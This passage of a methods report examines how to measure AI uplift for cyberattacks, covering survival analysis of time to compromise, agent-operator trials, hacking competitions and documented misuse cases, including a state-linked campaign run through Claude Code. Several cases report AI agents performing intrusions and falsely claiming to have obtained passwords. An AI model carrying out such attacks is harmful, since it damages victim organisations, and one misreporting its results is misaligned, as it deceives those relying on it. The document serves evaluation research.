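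Cost is a poor guide to where novices fail, though, because a stage that takes a Google expert an hour may stop a beginner completely. The 13 attacks were also exceptionally damaging, and governments carried out several of them, so the cost shares may be quite different for ordinary crime.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025, presents nine risk models that estimate annual economic damage. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. The chance of success is the product of the estimated chances of completing each relevant ATT&CK tactic, given that the attacker completed the one before.

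Nine human experts estimated the effects of AI for one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated the experts for the other eight. The results suggest that AI available in late 2025 raised the chance of success in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest gains tended to be in getting in, running malicious code and causing the final damage, but they varied greatly between scenarios. This doesn't contradict RAND's finding about early questions, because the scenarios cover different attackers and the estimates rest on judgement rather than observed attacks.

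Multiplying the stage probabilities assumes that attackers need every stage, with no alternative route, and that each stage either succeeds or fails. Each probability must also describe the attackers who would reach that stage, not everyone who starts. The researchers acknowledge that their models leave out partial success and alternative paths. Small errors can also compound. If experts overestimate the probability of each of ten stages by 10%, the estimated chance of success is 2.6 times the true value. This error cancels out of the estimated uplift only if the experts make the same mistakes for attackers with and without AI.

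Onboarding creates another difficulty because some of the models treat reconnaissance and preparation as certain to succeed and count failures there as attacks that never start. Uplift on a trial's first question might then belong in the number of attempts rather than the chance of success, and including it in both would double-count it.

The researchers would prefer controlled uplift studies to expert estimates, but they note that such trials are expensive and that nobody could run a realistic one on top-level government espionage. Trials of simpler attacks could still replace some of the estimates. They would be most useful if researchers published each participant's pretest score and completed stages, because modellers could then estimate how success at one stage relates to success at the next.

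## Time to compromise and survival analysis

Time to compromise is the time from the start of an attempt to a defined and verified success. It adds a measure of speed to stage scores, which show only how far participants got.

Faster attackers can carry out more attacks, reach more machines before the owners install a patch, and finish before defenders can stop them. TechCentral.ie's *Nine out of 10 attacks effective in minutes* cites Verizon's 2016 report on data breaches, which found that attackers compromised their targets within minutes in 93% of cases, while 83% of victims took weeks or more to find out. If those figures still hold, an AI that cut a break-in from ten minutes to five would make little difference, but one that cut the search for valuable data from six weeks to a day could let the intruder leave before anyone noticed.

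### Starting and stopping the clock

It is fairer to start the clock when participants receive the task, because that moment is defined the same way in both arms. Starting at the first command sent to the target leaves out planning, which AI may shorten or lengthen. The clock should stop when the target's own records show success. If a participant becomes administrator after 3 hours 10 minutes and submits the flag half an hour later, the time to compromise is 3 hours 10 minutes.

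Stopping the clock during breaks can be unfair. If a scan or an AI model keeps running during a one-hour lunch, the participant's recorded time leaves out an hour of work. Researchers can either pause the machines whenever they stop the clock, or leave the clock running and give everyone the same breaks.

Time to compromise should include time spent waiting for a model's output, because real attackers wait too. In one exchange that Wan and colleagues reproduce from Meta's trial, Llama took 37 seconds to answer a question about printers. Twenty answers like that would take about 12 minutes of a one-hour session. A faster service would save most of that time without giving better advice, so researchers should also record how long people waited. Hands-on time can reveal an uplift that elapsed time misses. If an attack takes four hours in both arms, but people with AI work for only one of those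 hours, they could perhaps run several attacks at once.

All participants need the same session limit, and researchers should decide in advance whether to announce it. Participants who know they have 20 minutes left may abandon a slow, promising approach for a faster one that is less likely to work.

### From student intruders to models of attack time

Researchers borrowed the idea of measuring how long attacks take from reliability engineering, which estimates how long a machine will run before it fails. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) pointed out that a system nobody attacks can go for years without a breach, so calendar time is a poor measure of how well a system resists attack. They proposed measuring the attacker's effort instead, which includes working time, money, experience and ability. Some effort takes almost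 no time, such as a bribe, whose success depends on its size.

Effort turned out to be hard to measure. In *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993), 13 students at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden attacked a working network of 22 Unix workstations over seven weeks. Some included planning in the hours they reported, while others counted only time at the keyboard. Students who ran several attacks at once couldn't divide their hours among the attacks. One password-guessing program ran for about 24 hours on all 22 workstations, which used about 528 hours of machine time but required little work from the student. The researchers expected a deadline to change how the students behaved, so they announced one only after activity had dwindled.

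*A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) divides an attacker's work into three phases, based on experiments of this kind. Breaches are rare in the learning phase, much more likely in the standard attack phase, when attackers use known methods, and rare again in the innovative phase, when attackers have to devise new ones.

Within the standard phase, the times between breaches fitted an exponential distribution. Under this distribution, the chance of a breach in the next hour stays the same however long the attacker has been trying. If the average time is m, the share of attackers still without a breach after time t is exp(−t/m). With an average of four hours, 37% would still have no breach after four hours and 14% after eight.

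This finding may not apply to beginners in a one-day trial, who could spend most of the session in the learning phase. In their earlier paper, *An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process* (1996), Jonsson and Olovsson attribute any breach in that phase to luck. If AI mainly shortens the learning phase, most of its effect will come early in the session.

McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, built a formula for the average time an attacker needs to gain a given level of access to one component of a system. It combines three situations:

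- The attacker already has an exploit for a known flaw. This takes one day on average, with times following a beta distribution, which has a fixed maximum.
- The flaw is known, but the attacker has to find or write an exploit. Each flaw tried takes 5.8 days on average, with times following a gamma distribution, which has no maximum.
- The attacker needs a new flaw. The waiting time is exponential, and the average total ranges from 21 days for an expert to 193 for a novice.

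In the case study, an industrial control system, the weakest component had 19 known flaws. The formula gives an expert about a 60% chance of having a suitable exploit ready, so the expected time is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5.8 = 2.9 days. A novice would need 55.5 days. If AI gave novices all of an expert's exploits and skill in using them, the model would predict that they work 19 times as fast.

That prediction depends on the model's assumptions, which are mostly guesses. McQueen and colleagues chose the one-day average "somewhat arbitrarily". It falls between a consultant's estimate of a few days and the roughly four hours that pairs of amateurs needed in Jonsson's experiments. They had not validated the beta and gamma distributions. *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* later revised the method because of its mathematical and methodological shortcomings.

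*A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (Holm, 2014) tested the exponential assumption on intrusions detected across more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. A log-normal distribution was a better fit for the times between intrusions, and a Pareto distribution was a better fit for the time to the first intrusion. Both make very long times more likely than an exponential distribution does. This doesn't refute the student experiments, because Holm measured calendar time, including periods when nobody was attacking.

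Differences in skill between participants can also produce long times to compromise. Suppose half of a group has a 50% chance of success in every hour and the other half has a 5% chance. In the first hour, 27.5% of the group succeeds. By the fifth hour, most of the stronger half has finished, and only 8% of those still trying succeed, although each person's chance has stayed the same. Analysts should therefore not assume exponentially distributed times in a trial with participants of mixed skill.

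### When the session ends before success

When a participant stops or the session ends before success, the time to compromise is censored, meaning researchers know only that it is longer than the time they observed. Excluding censored participants can reverse a trial's result.

The people who succeed can take longer on average with AI even if AI slows nobody down. Suppose a trial has ten people in each arm and an eight-hour limit. In the control arm, two people succeed, after 2 and 3 hours. In the AI arm, six succeed, after 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 hours. The finishers average 2.5 hours without AI and 4.5 hours with it. The four later successes raise the AI arm's average, but they may come from people who would not have finished without AI.

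The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses everyone's time, including the people who never finished. It estimates S(t), the share of people who have not yet succeeded at time t:

S(t) = ∏(1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

The product has one factor for each time up to t at which somebody succeeded. In each factor, dᵢ is the number of people who succeeded at that time and nᵢ is the number still trying just before it.

| Hours | Control: still trying | Control: succeed | Control: S(t) | AI: still trying | AI: succeed | AI: S(t) |
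|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 0.8 | 8 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 8 | 0 | 0.8 | 7 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 8 | 0 | 0.8 | 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 8 | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 1 | 0.4 |

So far the estimate only repeats the success rates, 20% and 60%, but it becomes more useful when someone leaves early. If an unsuccessful control participant leaves after 2.5 hours, only eight people are still trying when the second success comes at 3 hours. Control survival is then 0.9 × 7/8 = 0.7875 instead of 0.8. The person who left counts towards the estimate only while they took part.

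The control arm has no median time to compromise, because fewer than half of its members succeeded. Researchers can instead report the restricted mean time, which is the average time people spend without success, counting at most eight hours each. It equals the area under S(t). For the control arm, with nobody leaving early, it is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.8 = 6.9 hours. For the AI arm it is 5.9 hours, so AI saves an hour on average.

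The size of that saving depends on the session limit. The two curves are identical for the first four hours, so a four-hour trial would have found a restricted mean of 3.7 hours in both arms and no benefit from AI.

The log-rank test checks whether two survival curves differ by more than chance would explain. At each success, it calculates the expected number of successes in each arm if AI made no difference. When a success occurs at 5 hours, for example, eight control participants and seven with AI are still trying, so the expected number for the AI arm is 7/15. Over the whole session, the AI arm had 6 successes against 3.8 expected, and the control arm had 2 against 4.2 expected. The difference is not significant (p = 0.11).

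The hazard ratio compares how quickly the people still trying succeed in each arm. Here it is about 3.4, so at any moment, someone still trying with AI is about 3.4 times as likely to succeed as someone still trying without it. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 17. If times are exponentially distributed, a hazard ratio of 2 means that people finish in half the time on average, but this isn't generally true of other distributions.

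The precision of a hazard ratio depends mainly on the number of successes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true ratio of 2, a trial needs about 65 successes across both arms. If 30% of participants succeed, that takes about 220 people. Completion times add very little information on an attack chain that almost nobody finishes, like the two harder chains in RAND's trial.

### RAND's finishing times

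Aguirre and colleagues report that technical participants who finished a challenge did so 1.4 times as fast with AI, compared with the 2.2-fold difference among novices who finished. Neither difference was significant. Both figures leave out everyone who ran out of time, and this exclusion can hide much of a real speed-up.

Suppose five people would need 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 hours to finish a challenge without AI, and AI halves those times to 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 hours. In an eight-hour session, two people would finish without AI and four would finish with it. The finishers' average time would be 4 hours in both cases, even though AI made everyone twice as fast.

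If AI helped more of RAND's novices finish, as the results on the easiest chain suggest, the ratio of 2.2 may be too low. The gap between novices and technical participants may also be understated, since AI seems to have added more finishers among the novices.

But the ratio could be too high if it combines challenges of different lengths. Suppose an easy challenge takes one hour and a hard one takes five, with or without AI. Five people in the control arm finish each challenge, so the average completion time is 3 hours. If AI enables ten more people to finish the easy challenge, the AI arm's average is 2 hours, although nobody worked faster. Separate survival curves for each challenge, with every participant included, would avoid both errors.

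Averaging only the times of experts who finish a task can also distort the human baselines used to describe AI, because the task will look shorter than it is for most people. AISI uses human baselines to estimate the length of tasks that models can complete. It timed experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

### Several times from one person

Meta's trial recorded up to four completion times per person in each hour, one for each phase of the attack. Wan and colleagues report that novices spent about 9 minutes less per phase with Llama and experts just under 2 minutes less, but neither difference was significant. They add that, without Llama, novices would not have taken much longer on the phases where it may have made them faster.

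They also plotted the share of started phases that people completed within a given number of minutes of starting them. These curves are better than an average completion time for finishers because they include unfinished phases in the total. But someone who starts a phase 50 minutes into the session has only 10 minutes to complete it. If they don't, the curves also count that phase as unfinished at 20, 30 and 40 minutes, even though the session ended before then.

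In a hypothetical one-hour session, ten people start a phase immediately and ten start it after 40 minutes. Everyone has a 30% chance of completing it within 20 minutes of starting and a 60% chance within 40. Three people in each group finish within 20 minutes, and three more early starters finish within 40. The other seven late starters run out of time. Dividing completions by participants gives a 40-minute completion rate of 9 in 20, or 45%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate counts the late starters only for the 20 minutes they could be observed, and correctly gives 60%.

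Even this correction can fail, because people who start a phase late are often slower and would probably also have taken longer to finish it. It is simpler to time every phase from the start of the session, when everyone has the same hour ahead of them.

Several times from one person also contain less information than the same number from different people. If 80 people each attempt three challenges and each person's results correlate at 0.5, the 240 results contain only about as much information as 120 independent ones. Researchers who treat all 240 as independent will report confidence intervals that are too narrow. They can correct for this by clustering the standard errors by person, or by using a frailty model, which gives each person their own underlying speed.

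### When AI's effect changes during the session

A single hazard ratio assumes that AI multiplies the chance of success by the same amount throughout the session (proportional hazards). This is doubtful if AI mostly helps people get started, as the onboarding effect in RAND's trial suggests. In the following invented trial, each arm has 100 people.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed after 2 hours | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
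| Succeed after 6 hours | 30 of the remaining 80 | 10 of the remaining 60 |
| Succeed within 8 hours | 50 | 50 |
| Restricted mean time | 6.2 hours | 5.4 hours |

Among people who have not yet succeeded, those with AI are twice as likely to succeed at 2 hours, but less than half as likely at 6. The hazard ratio for the whole session is only slightly above 1, which does not reflect the effect at either time, and the log-rank test shows no significant difference (p = 0.5). The restricted mean time to success, however, is significantly shorter with AI, by 0.8 hours (p = 0.03). Researchers should choose their main measure before the trial, because choosing it afterwards could produce either conclusion.

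The participants still trying at 6 hours may be less skilled in the AI arm than in the control arm, so the table doesn't show that AI hurts performance later in the session.

### People who would never succeed

Some novices would not break in however long they had. If their share is π, the survival curve is

S(t) = π + (1 − π)S₀(t)

where S₀(t) is the curve for people who would eventually succeed. AI can reduce π, which creates more attackers, or make S₀ fall faster, which makes capable attackers quicker.

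The restricted mean combines AI's effect on how many people succeed with its effect on how quickly they succeed. Suppose 20% of people succeed without AI, each after four hours of an eight-hour session. The restricted mean is then 7.2 hours. If AI doubles the share who succeed to 40% and leaves their speed unchanged, the mean falls to 6.4 hours. It would also be 6.4 hours if the share stayed at 20% but those people succeeded instantly. Researchers should therefore report the success rate alongside the restricted mean.

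Separating the effects requires a session long enough for the curves to level off. In the case with ten people per arm, nobody in the control arm succeeds after 3 hours, which suggests that the other eight were stuck. The AI arm has a success every hour until the seventh, so some of its remaining four members might just have needed longer.

### People who give up

The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that people who leave early would have done as well as those who stay. That is reasonable if someone leaves to catch a train, but not if they leave because they are stuck.

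Suppose 20 of 100 control participants succeed after 2 hours. An hour later, 40 others give up, none of whom would have succeeded. Of the 40 who remain, 10 succeed after 5 hours. The true success rate is 30%, but the rate estimated from the survival curve is 1 − 0.8 × 30/40 = 40%. If 40 of 100 people succeed in the AI arm and nobody gives up, AI has raised the success rate by 10 percentage points, but the survival curves show no uplift at the end of the session. This bias is likely if AI keeps people motivated, because more people will then give up in the control arm.

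Researchers should record why each participant leaves early. They can count someone who gives up as unsuccessful until the session limit, and censor someone who leaves for an unrelated reason at the time of departure. When the reason is unclear, they should report whether the result changes between the two assumptions. If a defender removes the attacker, that is a competing outcome and needs its own analysis.

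Participants can also leave because they succeeded. At Chalmers, some students stopped taking part once they controlled the server, disappointed that it had been so easy. Their leaving doesn't affect the time to a first breach, but it removes some of the most capable people from any later comparison of times between breaches.

### Hack The Box's falling solve times

Times from different events may not be comparable even when the same organisation records them. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that the median solve in the company's annual business competition came 1,564 minutes after the start in 2024, 978 in 2025 and 827 in 2026, a fall of 47% in two years. Hack The Box considers AI a leading cause.

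The fall in median solve times doesn't measure how much faster people became, because the clock ran from the start of the event, not from when a team opened a challenge. The medians also cover only recorded solves, and the set of challenges changed from year to year. The report calls the mix of difficulty comparable but warns that the figures are not a fixed comparison of skill.

A small change in the mix of easy and hard solves can change the median solve time a lot. Suppose a competition has 50 solves of easy challenges after 5 hours and 60 of hard ones after 26 hours, so the median is 26 hours. If the next year's event has 20 more easy solves and everything else stays the same, the median drops to 5 hours. However, more teams completed every challenge in 2026, and if their extra solves came late, they would have raised the median and hidden some of the improvement.

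A fairer comparison would repeat some unpublished challenges every year, start the clock when a team opens each one, and include the teams that never solved it. The NeuroGrid competition comes closer to this, because teams with and without AI faced the same challenges. Hack The Box found that, among the top 5% of teams, those with AI had 1.69 times the solve rate of those without it and worked three to four times as fast. But teams chose whether to use AI, and the speed figures leave out failed attempts if they cover only solved challenges.

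## People who direct autonomous agents

Participants who direct an agent set the goal and supervise while the agent runs commands, reads the output and decides what to try next. Participants with a chatbot have to describe the problem, run the commands it suggests and tell it what happened. Using an agent removes some of the obstacles that held novices back in the chatbot trials, such as mistyped commands and questions that left out the key error message. But participants have to get the agent working, notice when it is stuck and tell real results from invented ones.

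Switching from a chatbot to an autonomous agent is a smaller change than it sounds for people who already do whatever the chatbot suggests. At the William & Mary competition, where participants had a chat assistant, 41% expected to reject some of its suggestions, but Tang and colleagues found that they rejected fewer than 1% of the commands. They typically sent the output back within 23 seconds of receiving a command. The challenge designer, who reviewed some of the logs, thought these participants were acting as little more than an interface between the AI and the system.

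### Specifying the AI treatment

In a trial with agents, the treatment includes the software around the model, which can matter as much as the model. During the same competition, the researchers ran four agent programs on the 17 challenges, each with three Claude models. With Sonnet 4.5, the best program solved 12 challenges and the worst solved 3. The best program solved only 3 with Haiku 3.5, a weaker model. The two more successful programs could install tools and run any command, while the other two, built for CTF challenges, relied on fixed or unfamiliar tools.

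| Part of the treatment | What researchers should fix and report | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and settings | The provider updates the model halfway through the trial |
| Agent software | Version, standing instructions, memory and number of agents running at once | Two participants with the same model get very different results |
| Tools | Installed programs, internet access and commands the agent can run without approval | An agent fails because it has no graphical display |
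| Token budget | Limit per attempt and number of attempts | A larger budget looks like greater skill |
| Safeguards | Misuse filters, account permissions and every refusal | Some participants get a more permissive system than others |
| Operator training | Length, content, sample prompts and help with setup | The researchers' prompts do the operator's work |

The budget deserves particular care because a larger one can improve results without any skill from the operator, as AISI's range tests showed. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance rose by a similar amount each time the budget grew by the same factor, with no sign of a plateau. If professionals in a trial bring their own paid accounts while novices use a small free allowance, the professionals may do better only because their agents run for longer.

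Researchers also have to decide whether setup is part of the task. Suppose 60 of 100 novices install an agent, and 54 of those break in. If the trial measures what novices can do from scratch, the other 40 count as failures and the success rate is 54%. If the researchers install the agent for everyone, the rate might be 90%. The higher figure may become more relevant as installation gets easier.

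Safeguards can interrupt both chatbots and agents. If a refusal stops an agent overnight, the operator may lose hours before noticing.

### Three comparisons

Kelly and colleagues avoid "uplift" as a main term because it doesn't specify a study's design, the quantity the study estimates, or the direction of the effect. The quantity is especially easy to confuse in a trial with agents. In this invented example, everyone attacks the same network under the same time limit.

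| Attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Novice alone | 5% |
| Expert alone | 60% |
| Agent alone | 70% |
| Novice with agent | 70% |
| Expert with agent | 85% |

The uplift from agents is 65 percentage points for novices and 25 for experts. Compared with the agent working alone, novices add nothing and experts add 15 points. Expertise still matters when everyone has an agent, but the gap between experts and novices shrinks from 55 points to 15.

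Although the novices add nothing to the agent's performance, their uplift is real because nearly all of them would have failed without it. If novices using the agent do as well as the agent does unsupervised, the number of potential attackers depends mainly on who can get access to the agent, and very little on training or experience.

The average contribution can also be zero because helpful and harmful actions cancel out. Novices might rescue 10 runs in 100 by pointing out a mistake and ruin another 10 by interrupting an attack that was about to work. Better training might prevent the harm and keep the benefit.

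The uplift in this example is much easier to detect than the difference between operators. A trial would need only about 10 novices in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the 65-point uplift. Detecting the 15-point gap between expert and novice operators would take about 120 people in each group.

The "agent alone" condition needs a careful definition because someone still has to choose the target and write the first instruction. Researchers should write one standard instruction before the trial, send no further messages, and allow the same budget and number of attempts as in the human groups. Otherwise, an agent that gets three attempts may seem to outperform operators who get one.

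### Measuring what an operator contributes

The simplest measure is the number of interventions, meaning messages or actions after the first instruction. This count is a poor measure by itself, because a nervous beginner may tell an agent to continue 50 times while an expert redirects it once. Settings also affect the count. Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of prompt logs that attackers left behind, describes one attacker whose agent could run 121 kinds of command without asking. An operator with those settings would give fewer approvals than one who had to allow every command, even if both watched the agent equally closely.

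Researchers can test whether an operator's intervention helped an agent by saving the network and the agent's memory just before the operator steps in, then restarting several copies, some with the operator's message and some without. If 14 of 20 copies succeed with the message and 4 of 20 succeed without it, the message raised the chance of success by an estimated 50 percentage points. Researchers couldn't do this with a human attacker, who would remember the first attempt.

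Corrections are interventions that fix an agent's mistake. The logs Talos studied include those of a bulk-mail operator with limited programming skill who had an AI build and run an entire mailing system. The operator knew enough about email to notice that the AI's delivery statistics were implausible. A trial that measured only programming or hacking skill might miss such knowledge. Researchers should record which mistakes an operator catches or misses and which correct actions the operator overrules.

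Markovic (2026), in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, describes a review of 111 studies that found agents lose track of passwords, open sessions and routes between stages of an attack. An operator could help just by keeping good notes. But such a review inevitably covers many older models, and the newest ones took over AISI's Zero Energy network without help, so an operator's notes may already be less useful.

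An operator's choice of target can matter more than anything they do afterwards, but a trial can't measure the effect of that choice if everyone attacks the same network. Researchers could instead offer ten networks, only three of which the agent can break into in the time allowed, and compare participants' choices with the agent's own.

Researchers can measure how well operators verify an agent's work by comparing the agent's reported results with those the operator accepts. If an agent reports 20 stolen passwords and only 12 work, a careful operator will find this out before relying on them. CTF challenges remove most of this checking because the scoring system immediately rejects a false flag.

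Minutes of attention per success show how many attacks one person could run. Suppose ten people work for eight hours each without AI and one succeeds, which takes 4,800 minutes of attention for one success. Another ten people each supervise an agent for 30 minutes and six succeed, which takes 50 minutes per success. The success rate is six times as high, but each success takes only 1/96 as much attention. The calculation must include time spent on failed attempts and time spent reading the agent's output, even though reading doesn't appear in a log of key presses.

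### The William & Mary competition

William & Mary and IBM's study of 41 competitors had no control arm, but its results can be used to compare autonomous agents with teams of people, many of whom used a chat assistant that ran on the same models.

The best agent scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, enough for second place among the human teams, and cost about $95 in model fees. Tang and colleagues report that it reached this score in roughly four hours of running time, about a fifth of the time the competition allowed. This comparison overstates the agent's speed advantage, because the human teams' clock kept running while they ate and slept. The agent's average times per challenge in the study also add up to nearly 15 hours across all 17 challenges, so the four hours probably exclude most of the time it spent on challenges it failed.

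The researchers then asked the agent's developers to help it with the five challenges it had failed. With their help, it solved two more, which raised its score to 5,700, enough to have won the competition. One of the two involved a program with a graphical window, and the agent had used up its budget trying to run it on a system with no display. A person with reverse-engineering experience told it to examine the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested looking at more of the program, but the agent did the remaining work itself.

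This is good evidence that a few well-chosen interventions can help a stuck agent succeed. It is weak evidence about ordinary operators, because the people helping were the agent's own developers, who already knew which challenges it had failed. The agent also got more time. A fairer test would have given another copy of the agent the same five challenges, extra time and budget, but no human help.

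### RAND's retest with agents

For the retest published in June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues gave the challenges from RAND's human trial to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming and other computer work, using the models Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, including those that almost nobody in the human trial had completed, and solving them all cost less than $20.

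The researchers ran the agent themselves. Their prompts were simple and contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and they stepped in only when a process stopped responding. They conclude that people without any expertise can now solve these challenges if they can install Claude Code.

That conclusion is probably right for many novices, but the retest was not a randomised trial of novices. RAND recruited no new participants, assigned nobody to work with or without the agent, and didn't measure how many beginners could install it or recognise a stalled process. The researchers also knew that every challenge had a solution, which could make it easier to trust a simple approach and keep going. They came close to measuring the agent alone rather than a novice working with it.

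No randomised trial of people directing hacking agents appears to have been published by early December 2026, although running an agent now costs a trivial amount compared with recruiting participants. Such a trial would be fairly simple. Researchers could randomly assign novices to use either an agent or web search on the same challenges, perhaps with a third group that had to install the agent without help. The agent needs less than an hour for each challenge, so even participants who lost half a day to setup could succeed.

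### NeuroGrid

The much larger NeuroGrid competition compared human-only teams with AI teams, in which people supervised agents. 958 human-only teams and 120 AI teams attempted at least one challenge. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* calls the event the largest controlled comparison of its kind, but the teams chose which group to join.

This self-selection could create a large gap in solve rates even if AI had no effect. Suppose strong teams solve 40% of challenges and weak teams solve 10%, with or without AI. If half the AI teams are strong but only a tenth of the human-only teams are, the AI teams will average 25% and the human-only teams 13%. Self-selection could also understate AI's benefit if weak teams chose AI to make up for their lack of skill.

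The headline result, a solve rate 3.2 times as high with AI, depends heavily on teams that solved nothing. These made up 54% of the active human-only teams but about 28% of the AI teams. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the average solve rate was 27% with AI and 16% without, or 1.7 times as high. Some human-only teams may have been casual visitors who tried one challenge and left, which is less likely for teams that took the time to connect an agent. However, leaving out teams with no solves could hide a real benefit if AI helped beginners solve their first challenge.

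Hack The Box's averaging method probably also raised the headline figure. It calculated the ratio of solve rates for each challenge, then averaged the ratios. For example, if AI teams solve an easy challenge 40% of the time and human-only teams solve it 20% of the time, the ratio is 2. If the rates for a hard challenge are 3% and 0.5%, the ratio is 6. The average ratio is 4, although the AI teams solve only 2.1 times as many challenges overall.

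AI's advantage was smaller among the top 5% of teams, which Hack The Box takes as a sign that experts need AI less. The evidence for this is weak, because Hack The Box selected these teams by their results. If it took the top 5% of a single leaderboard, it was comparing teams with similar scores, which would push the ratio towards 1 regardless of their skill. If it took the top 5% of each group, it included only six AI teams.

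The accounts also conflict on speed. The briefing reports that AI teams were 43% faster across all teams that solved challenges, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were marginally slower on average. The briefing used the median time for each challenge, so a few very slow solves, which affect an average more than a median, might explain the difference.

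Hack The Box has a commercial interest in the conclusions because it sells security training, and its briefing advises heads of security to train staff in both cybersecurity and the use of agents. The briefing also warns that beginners with AI suffer from a "productivity illusion", solving more without learning more, but the competition recorded flags and didn't test learning. This commercial interest is a reason to want outside researchers to analyse the team-level data, though it doesn't cast doubt on the counts of teams and flags.

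At Hack The Box's 2026 business competition, agents had their own accounts, which made their contribution more visible. The company reports that agents held 2.7% of the accounts and submitted 4.2% of the flags. The 4.2% could greatly understate AI's contribution, because people could also submit flags they had found with AI.

### Operators in real attacks

Some of the most detailed evidence about operators comes from criminals and spies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic attributes the group to the Chinese state. The group built a system that divided each attack among several agents. People chose the targets and approved the start of exploitation, the use of stolen passwords and the final selection of data to take. In a summary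 of the investigation, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, which involved extracting a database, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and the person for 5 to 20 minutes. People supplied about 1% to 14% of the combined time in these examples, not counting the time they spent building the system. These percentages don't measure how much people contributed, because someone who spends 5 minutes choosing the only vulnerable target may have determined the result.

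The people also had to check Claude's work, because it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports wider doubts among outside experts, who had found that agents couldn't complete multi-step tasks without human input and weren't much more effective than older automated tools. The best models have since completed AISI's ranges alone, so the objection about human input no longer holds for them. Testing whether agents are more effective than older tools would require a control arm of attackers using conventional automated tools, and neither Anthropic nor its critics had one.

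Less skilled attackers have also obtained working exploits from agents. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes more than 1,000 sessions that researchers recovered from a server the attacker had broken into. The attacker often gave vague orders such as "recon this", and Claude then looked for exposed services, wrote exploit code and collected data. Nothing in the logs confirms that the attacker made money. The attacker also asked Claude to edit a résumé that included their full name, which helped the researchers identify them.

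Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers more recent cases, from December 2025 to August 2026. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* highlights two Chinese undergraduates whose agents worked around the clock and produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The zero-days were unconfirmed, and the undergraduates may have been far from novices.

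Expertise still seems to matter in the prompt logs that Talos examined. Skilled attackers built sophisticated platforms and searched for zero-days, while beginners made working tools but could hardly improve them. One beginner got an AI to build a tool for flooding websites with traffic, then struggled to fix it. These findings are compatible with the 14 breaches if an agent can now handle many break-ins but a novice still doesn't know how to profit from them, stay hidden or repair what the agent built.

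None of these cases measures uplift, because nobody knows what the same attackers would have achieved without AI. Anthropic assesses uplift in speed, scale and depth, but its investigators have to estimate that baseline. The cases also leave out most failures. Anthropic chose its recent examples because they were notable, and the recovered logs come from attackers who made mistakes. Anthropic has also analysed a larger sample of 832 accounts that it banned over a year for malicious cyber activity, but this helps only partly because the sample excludes attackers who escaped detection.

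Researchers could still use the recovered logs to design a trial that gives an agent a novice's vague instructions on some copies of a range and an expert's instructions on others, with the same model and budget. This would test how much the wording matters without recruiting anyone, but not how well the novice or the expert would respond when the agent got stuck.

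## Comparing assisted novices with professional penetration testers

A large uplift can still leave novices far below the level that worries most organisations. If AI raises novices' success rate on an attack from 2% to 12%, they become six times as likely to break in but remain far behind professionals who succeed 70% of the time. Penetration testers are a useful comparison because they do legally what skilled criminals do, and their skills normally take years to learn.

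The results of the RAND trial by Aguirre and colleagues are hard to interpret partly because it had no professional group. Almost none of its participants finished the harder attack chains. If most professionals could have finished them in eight hours, novices with AI were still far behind professionals. If most professionals would also have failed, the chains were too hard to measure the gap between the two groups.

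### Three groups

To find out how close AI brings novices to professionals, a trial needs novices without AI, novices with AI and professionals without AI. In an invented example, all three groups attack the same network.

| Comparison | Success rates | Randomised? | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices with AI and novices without | 55% and 10% | Yes | An uplift of 45 points |
| Professionals and novices, both without AI | 60% and 10% | No | Expertise is worth 50 points on this task |
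| Professionals without AI and novices with AI | 60% and 55% | No | Novices with AI are 5 points behind |

AI has closed 45 points of the 50-point gap between novices and professionals. Comparing the two groups without AI is necessary because, if they did equally well, the task wouldn't require professional skill, and assisted novices matching the professionals would mean little.

Researchers can randomise novices' access to AI, but they can't randomly assign people to be professionals. The professionals may therefore also be older, more motivated or more used to the tools than the novices. These differences would be a serious problem in a study of the effects of training, but they matter less here because the aim is to find out whether novices with AI perform as well as professionals, whatever the source of the professionals' skill.

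Researchers should give every group the same task, time limit, instructions and scoring. They should also mix the groups' sessions over the same period, since professionals tested six months before the novices may have faced a slightly different network.

### Professionals with AI

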